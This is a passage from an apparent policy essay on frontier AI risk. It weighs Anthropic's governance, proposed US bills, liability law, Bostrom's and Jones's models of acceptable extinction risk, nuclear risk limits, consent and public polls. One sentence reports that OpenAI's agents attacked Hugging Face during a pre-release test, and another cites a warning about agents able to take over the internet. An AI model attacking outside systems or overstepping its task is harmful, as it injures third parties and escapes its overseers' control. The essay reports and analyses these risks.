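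That plan has two weak points. A lead is worth little if the other side can steal it, which is why Christiano wants security to come first. Using chip controls to lengthen the lead may also increase enmity, in the race model's sense, since each government would have more reason to fear the other's victory. The two governments can still cooperate on narrower matters, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help contain an accident, but neither government can use it to verify that the other has slowed down.

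#### Who could make Anthropic stop

Since October, Anthropic has told investors how it will govern itself as a public company. Public shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

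Shareholders who want faster growth therefore can't vote out a board that decides to stop. This unusual protection removes a common excuse for putting profit first. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their personal motive to continue, though the remaining 20% would still make them very rich.

But this structure allows Anthropic to stop without requiring it to. The trust chooses directors but doesn't run the company, so it would have to appoint people willing to overrule the founders, and they would have to act in time. Anthropic can also amend the trust's powers. The founders' special share protects them from investors who think they are being reckless as well as from impatient ones. Even if the board, the trust and all seven founders agreed to stop training, suppliers could still demand payment under Anthropic's agreements to spend $900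 billion on computing.

### Bills that would bind every company

If a law applied to every company, one that slowed down would no longer lose its place to a faster rival. In the invented example, a rule that cut every company's risk by a fifth would lower the total from 17.5% to 14%, a bigger reduction than the careful company achieved by joining the field. Anthropic's effect on legislation may therefore matter more than the safety of its own models.

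Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei defends the company's conduct over California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He says Anthropic sought the strictest rules politically achievable, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates attacked it for this. He also admits mistakes over a draft federal law that leaked, saying that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the clause on preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, was too broad.

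Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. In his post, which 凤凰网 reported on 7 December, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the five elements he had proposed the week before, and said its support would soon become clear. People can check that promise against the bills Congress considers.

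Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main features | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A revised version of her earlier bill, with the shared features above | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
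| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval before release may come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Has one Republican backer, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

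Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, and it would address much of the criticism of METR because its evaluators would work for the government. But even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, after the period covered by Amodei's warning about agents able to take over the internet, which ends in September 2027. None of the three proposals is law, and none would bind a Chinese company working in China. Until Congress acts, any American company that slows down more than California and New York require will do so by choice.

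## How much risk can be justified, and who may impose it

Surgeons, airlines and power companies all put lives at risk, but few people call them reckless. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have followed in their criminal laws, helps explain why. It calls people reckless only if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of their conduct and what they knew.

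Under the code, a person is negligent if they take the same kind of risk without noticing it when they should have. A company that publishes warnings can hardly claim it didn't notice the risk, so it would have to argue that its safeguards had made the risk from a particular model insubstantial, or that the risk was justified.

The code doesn't set a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the code's Reporter, the scholar responsible for the draft, on a surgeon whose operation will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has "no other, safer chance". The Reporter conceded that no formula can settle such cases, and that a jury must decide whether to condemn the conduct.

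Whether frontier developers can use the surgeon's defence depends on how much AI would benefit the people it endangers, and on whether delaying development would make it safer. A surgeon also normally has the patient's consent, which no developer has from the rest of humanity.

### Who pays for an accident

Victims can also sue. In an ordinary civil case they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company can't defend itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for skipping a cheap precaution even if none of its competitors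 takes it.

A developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing under this rule, however many people its model killed. Strict liability would make it pay anyway. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which can hurt bystanders even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill. Either proposal would extend strict liability well beyond the cases where courts usually apply it.

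Strict liability allows a company to do something dangerous, such as blasting a tunnel, as long as it pays for the damage. That could work for an AI accident that killed fifty people, but a much larger disaster could do more harm than the developer could pay for, and an extinction would leave nobody alive to claim compensation. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, more than six times the value of Anthropic at its share sale.

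Weil has proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages aimed at uninsurable risks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes an approach borrowed from nuclear power, in which the developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a fixed limit. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it. Kierans and colleagues point out, in discussing the American nuclear industry, that a cap on liability doesn't reduce the danger itself.

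In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) thinks lawsuits are inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some ways make things worse. One of his concerns is that society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the dangers before harm occurs. He is surely right that compensation comes too late for the largest disasters, but a regulator who acts beforehand has to decide how much risk to allow.

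### The case that delay kills

Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would lead to deaths. He called it a form of murder to block AI that would have saved lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work did much to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play stay alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will eventually die. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

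Suppose you can expect to live another *L* years without superintelligence, and *L′* years if developers build it and all goes well. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it gives you an average of (1 − *p*) × *L′* years, so you gain if:

(1 − *p*) × *L′* > *L*, which means *p* < 1 − *L*/*L′*

Bostrom takes *L* to be 40 years, roughly the average for people alive today. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 67%. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, people would live around 1,400 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%, even with no improvement in the quality of life.

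The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% assumes that superintelligence would soon deliver medicine far beyond today's, and that people could never get such medicine another way. Bostrom accepts that an independent breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait.

The formula also ignores how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone would then count the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan mass murder. At most, the formula shows what risk a self-interested person might accept, which doesn't establish what risk a company may impose on other people.

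If we simply count deaths, the case for AI is even stronger when the danger is mass casualties rather than extinction. If AI prevented 1% of the world's deaths, it would save about 620,000 people a year. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people every year would barely reduce the net number saved. Anyone who thinks developers shouldn't run such a risk needs another reason, such as that they could easily have avoided it, or that they had no right to risk the lives of the people it killed.

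### How much people dislike a gamble

In Bostrom's simple formula, a coin toss that either doubles a person's remaining years or kills them immediately is break-even, though he acknowledges that few people would take that bet. When he changes the formula so that extra years gradually lose value, the best delay gets longer but the overall picture stays the same.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations. In a well-known experiment, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $1.39 million on average, but most people take the certain million.

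In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. How long society should run the AI depends heavily on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, society shouldn't start the AI in either case.

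Jones acknowledges that he made up the annual risks. In his second model, he avoids needing them by asking how large a single, immediate risk of extinction would be worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes everyone infinitely rich | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

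If γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 3% chance of extinction, because extra money does little for someone who already has plenty. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, so halving the death rate makes much larger risks acceptable. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends mostly on medical advances. Developers who cite economic growth alone can justify a risk of only a few percent, unless people are much less risk-averse than they seem.

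### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive now. He says in a note above the online version that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but that this "might never get done". That analysis would probably favour far more caution, because extinction would prevent every later life as well as ending the present ones, while somebody born in 2200 loses little if superintelligence arrives in 2060 rather than 2030. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from this standpoint if they make extinction less likely.

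In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2). But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives. This increase depends on treating the choice as now or never. If people could build the same AI more safely in thirty years, nearly all those generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk has stopped falling.

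The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), has some sympathy with counting future people but now thinks it impractical and unnecessary. One of Bostrom's conservative estimates is that ten thousand trillion people could live on Earth in future. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive now count. With estimates that include settling other galaxies, even absurdly small risks of extinction would outweigh everything else. Häggström thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

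### When waiting makes it safer

Delaying AI for a year could make it safer, but people would die during that year whom AI might have saved. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, then by a simple count the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save about 82 million expected lives and lose about 62 million. Lowering it from 3% to 2.7% would save only about 25 million, with the same loss. If AI would have prevented only half the deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by more than about 0.38 points.

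Bostrom's timing model makes the same comparison continuously. He assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, so that after *t* years the risk is *p₀*e^(−*rt*), where *p₀* is the starting risk and *r* the speed of safety progress. The best time to wait is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are people's yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, waiting doesn't pay. It produces these waits:

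| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime, and if it is fast, it is soon finished. The longest waits come at speeds in between, so even an argument for haste can support a delay of several years. But the top row also implies that the world should go ahead at once with a 50% chance of killing everyone, which shows how much the formula depends on the prospect of a 1,400-year life.

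Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers would learn most during that pause, when they had the finished system to study. Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023. But a system can do harm while its developers are still studying it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Häggström argues more generally that a developer has to run a model to test it and shouldn't assume that running it is safe.

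Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including driving the work into secret military programmes or less cooperative countries, and letting a temporary ban become permanent. A pause on training might also let faster chips and better methods accumulate, so that progress jumps when the pause ends. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That caveat matters because the whole table depends on how fast safety work is reducing the risk, which nobody has measured.

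Society could also spend more on safety without waiting. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that most versions of its model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

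### What other industries allow

Other dangerous industries work to numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Britain's nuclear regulator, which considers an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, the regulator has a stricter basic limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. In 1986, the American nuclear regulator adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people living nearby already face of dying in other accidents.

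The developers' estimates far exceed these limits. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, each person's risk of being killed by AI is about 1% a year, a hundred times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant. In Righetti's scenario, AI help with making viruses raises the annual risk of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points, an increase about 850 times the British limit for accidents that kill 100 people.

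Neither comparison is exact. A regulator can inspect a single power station, while an epidemic would also require someone who wanted to cause it, and AI may not yet help that person as much as the comparison assumes. Nuclear limits might also be looser if people thought the alternative to a reactor was certain death, as Bostrom thinks the alternative to superintelligence is. But these differences would have to explain a gap of several hundred times.

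During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their calculations suggested that it couldn't, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. Häggström concludes that the people in charge went ahead without being sure. He quotes a report that found such a reaction very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946, so it is imperfect evidence of what those in charge believed a year earlier.

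It is also unclear whether they had set a limit. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, later denied that there had been any such chance. If the figure is genuine, a 10% risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists also had a tested theory to calculate with, which AI developers lack.

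AI companies mostly avoid putting a number on the acceptable chance of disaster. Their safety frameworks instead set thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully numerical terms.

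Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do better by calculating expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success would do, then work out how much AI adds. This lets them compare companies' thresholds even when they are worded differently. For example, a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. But many of the inputs for cyberattacks are their own assumptions, and for biology they found too little evidence to set any number. This is a fair reason for companies not to publish a precise limit for biology, but it doesn't justify releasing models as if the risk were known to be low.

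The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He thinks AI might protect people from other extinction risks. Häggström warns against applying the 2% to each new model separately. If the risks were independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. At the pace of autumn 2026, the three leading companies would release 35 models in about fifteen months. The risks probably aren't independent, since a model much like a safe one is likely to be safe too, but an overall limit for the industry would still require a much lower limit for each release.

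### Risking other people's lives

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has begun to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. AI offers far more than five minutes, but the companies building it, unlike the driver, haven't asked the eight billion people their systems might kill.

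In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculations assume they want. He thinks an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has asked people, and he may be wrong, especially about those who are 85 or seriously ill.

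Bostrom accepts that the answer differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner. Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes have more reason to gamble than rich people do. By this reasoning, healthy, wealthy executives should be among the most cautious people, but they also stand to gain fortunes and fame that others won't share. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

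Philosophers who study risk give reasons to object to imposing it even if no disaster happens. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. Someone who buries mines in a field wrongs the people who have to cross it, including those who cross unharmed. People can sometimes avoid a dangerous field, but nobody can move out of reach of an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence.

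The obvious reply is that every large technology imposes risks on people without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and power stations pollute the air that others breathe. If each person had a veto, nobody could build a road. Häggström accepts this point and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything short of a veto isn't "informed consent", because it gives people no right to opt out.

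Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars because ambulances and deliveries reach them by road, and because the law makes drivers take tests, carry insurance and pay for the people they injure. Frontier AI could become part of such a system, but in late 2026 it wasn't. Developers in California had to publish their precautions but needed no licence, no insurer could cover the worst accidents, and nothing guaranteed that someone in Malawi would share in the benefits.

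Andreessen could answer that a pause also imposes a risk without consent. A woman with cancer hasn't agreed to wait, and a government that bans the research that would have saved her harms her rather than just failing to help. This is a good objection to a permanent ban but a poor one to a company's decision not to build something, because the company doesn't owe her a technology that may kill her neighbours. Most people also think it worse to kill someone than to let them die, which would favour caution even if the two sides of Bostrom's calculation were equal.

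### Could voters give permission?

If individual consent is impossible, Häggström thinks companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population "a reasonable ask". People accept laws made by parties they voted against, but his standard is demanding because no world election exists and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

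A vote also can't justify every harm. It can justify taxing a minority to build a dam, but not drowning them. Lawmakers could fairly authorise a risk from AI only if they and their supporters faced the same danger as everyone else, the benefits were shared widely, and they kept the power to stop the work. The risk of extinction falls on everyone equally, so in that respect a vote can justify it more easily than a danger that falls only on the poor. But children and future generations can't vote on it, and no later parliament could reverse an extinction.

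Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, whatever voters say. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm. No treaty sets out this duty for AI, so they are proposing a way to read existing law. Their reading would require regulation, but they don't specify how small the risk must be to satisfy the duty.

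Polls suggest the public wouldn't approve of how companies are developing AI. In a YouGov poll published in February 2025, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than people. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

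Both polls have interested sponsors. The campaign group Control AI commissioned the British one, and the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the other, had called for a pause in 2023. But the Pew Research Center, which doesn't take sides on the subject, found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life and only 10% were more excited than concerned. All three polls predate the break-ins of 2026. Voters have since rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them, though many were thinking about electricity bills and water rather than extinction.

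None of these polls asked people to weigh the danger against a cure for cancer or another thousand years of life, so they don't refute Bostrom. But they make it hard for a company to claim that the public has accepted the risk. The MONITOR Act would require approval from only one country, and after the company had built the model, but a public official would at least have to approve the model before its release.
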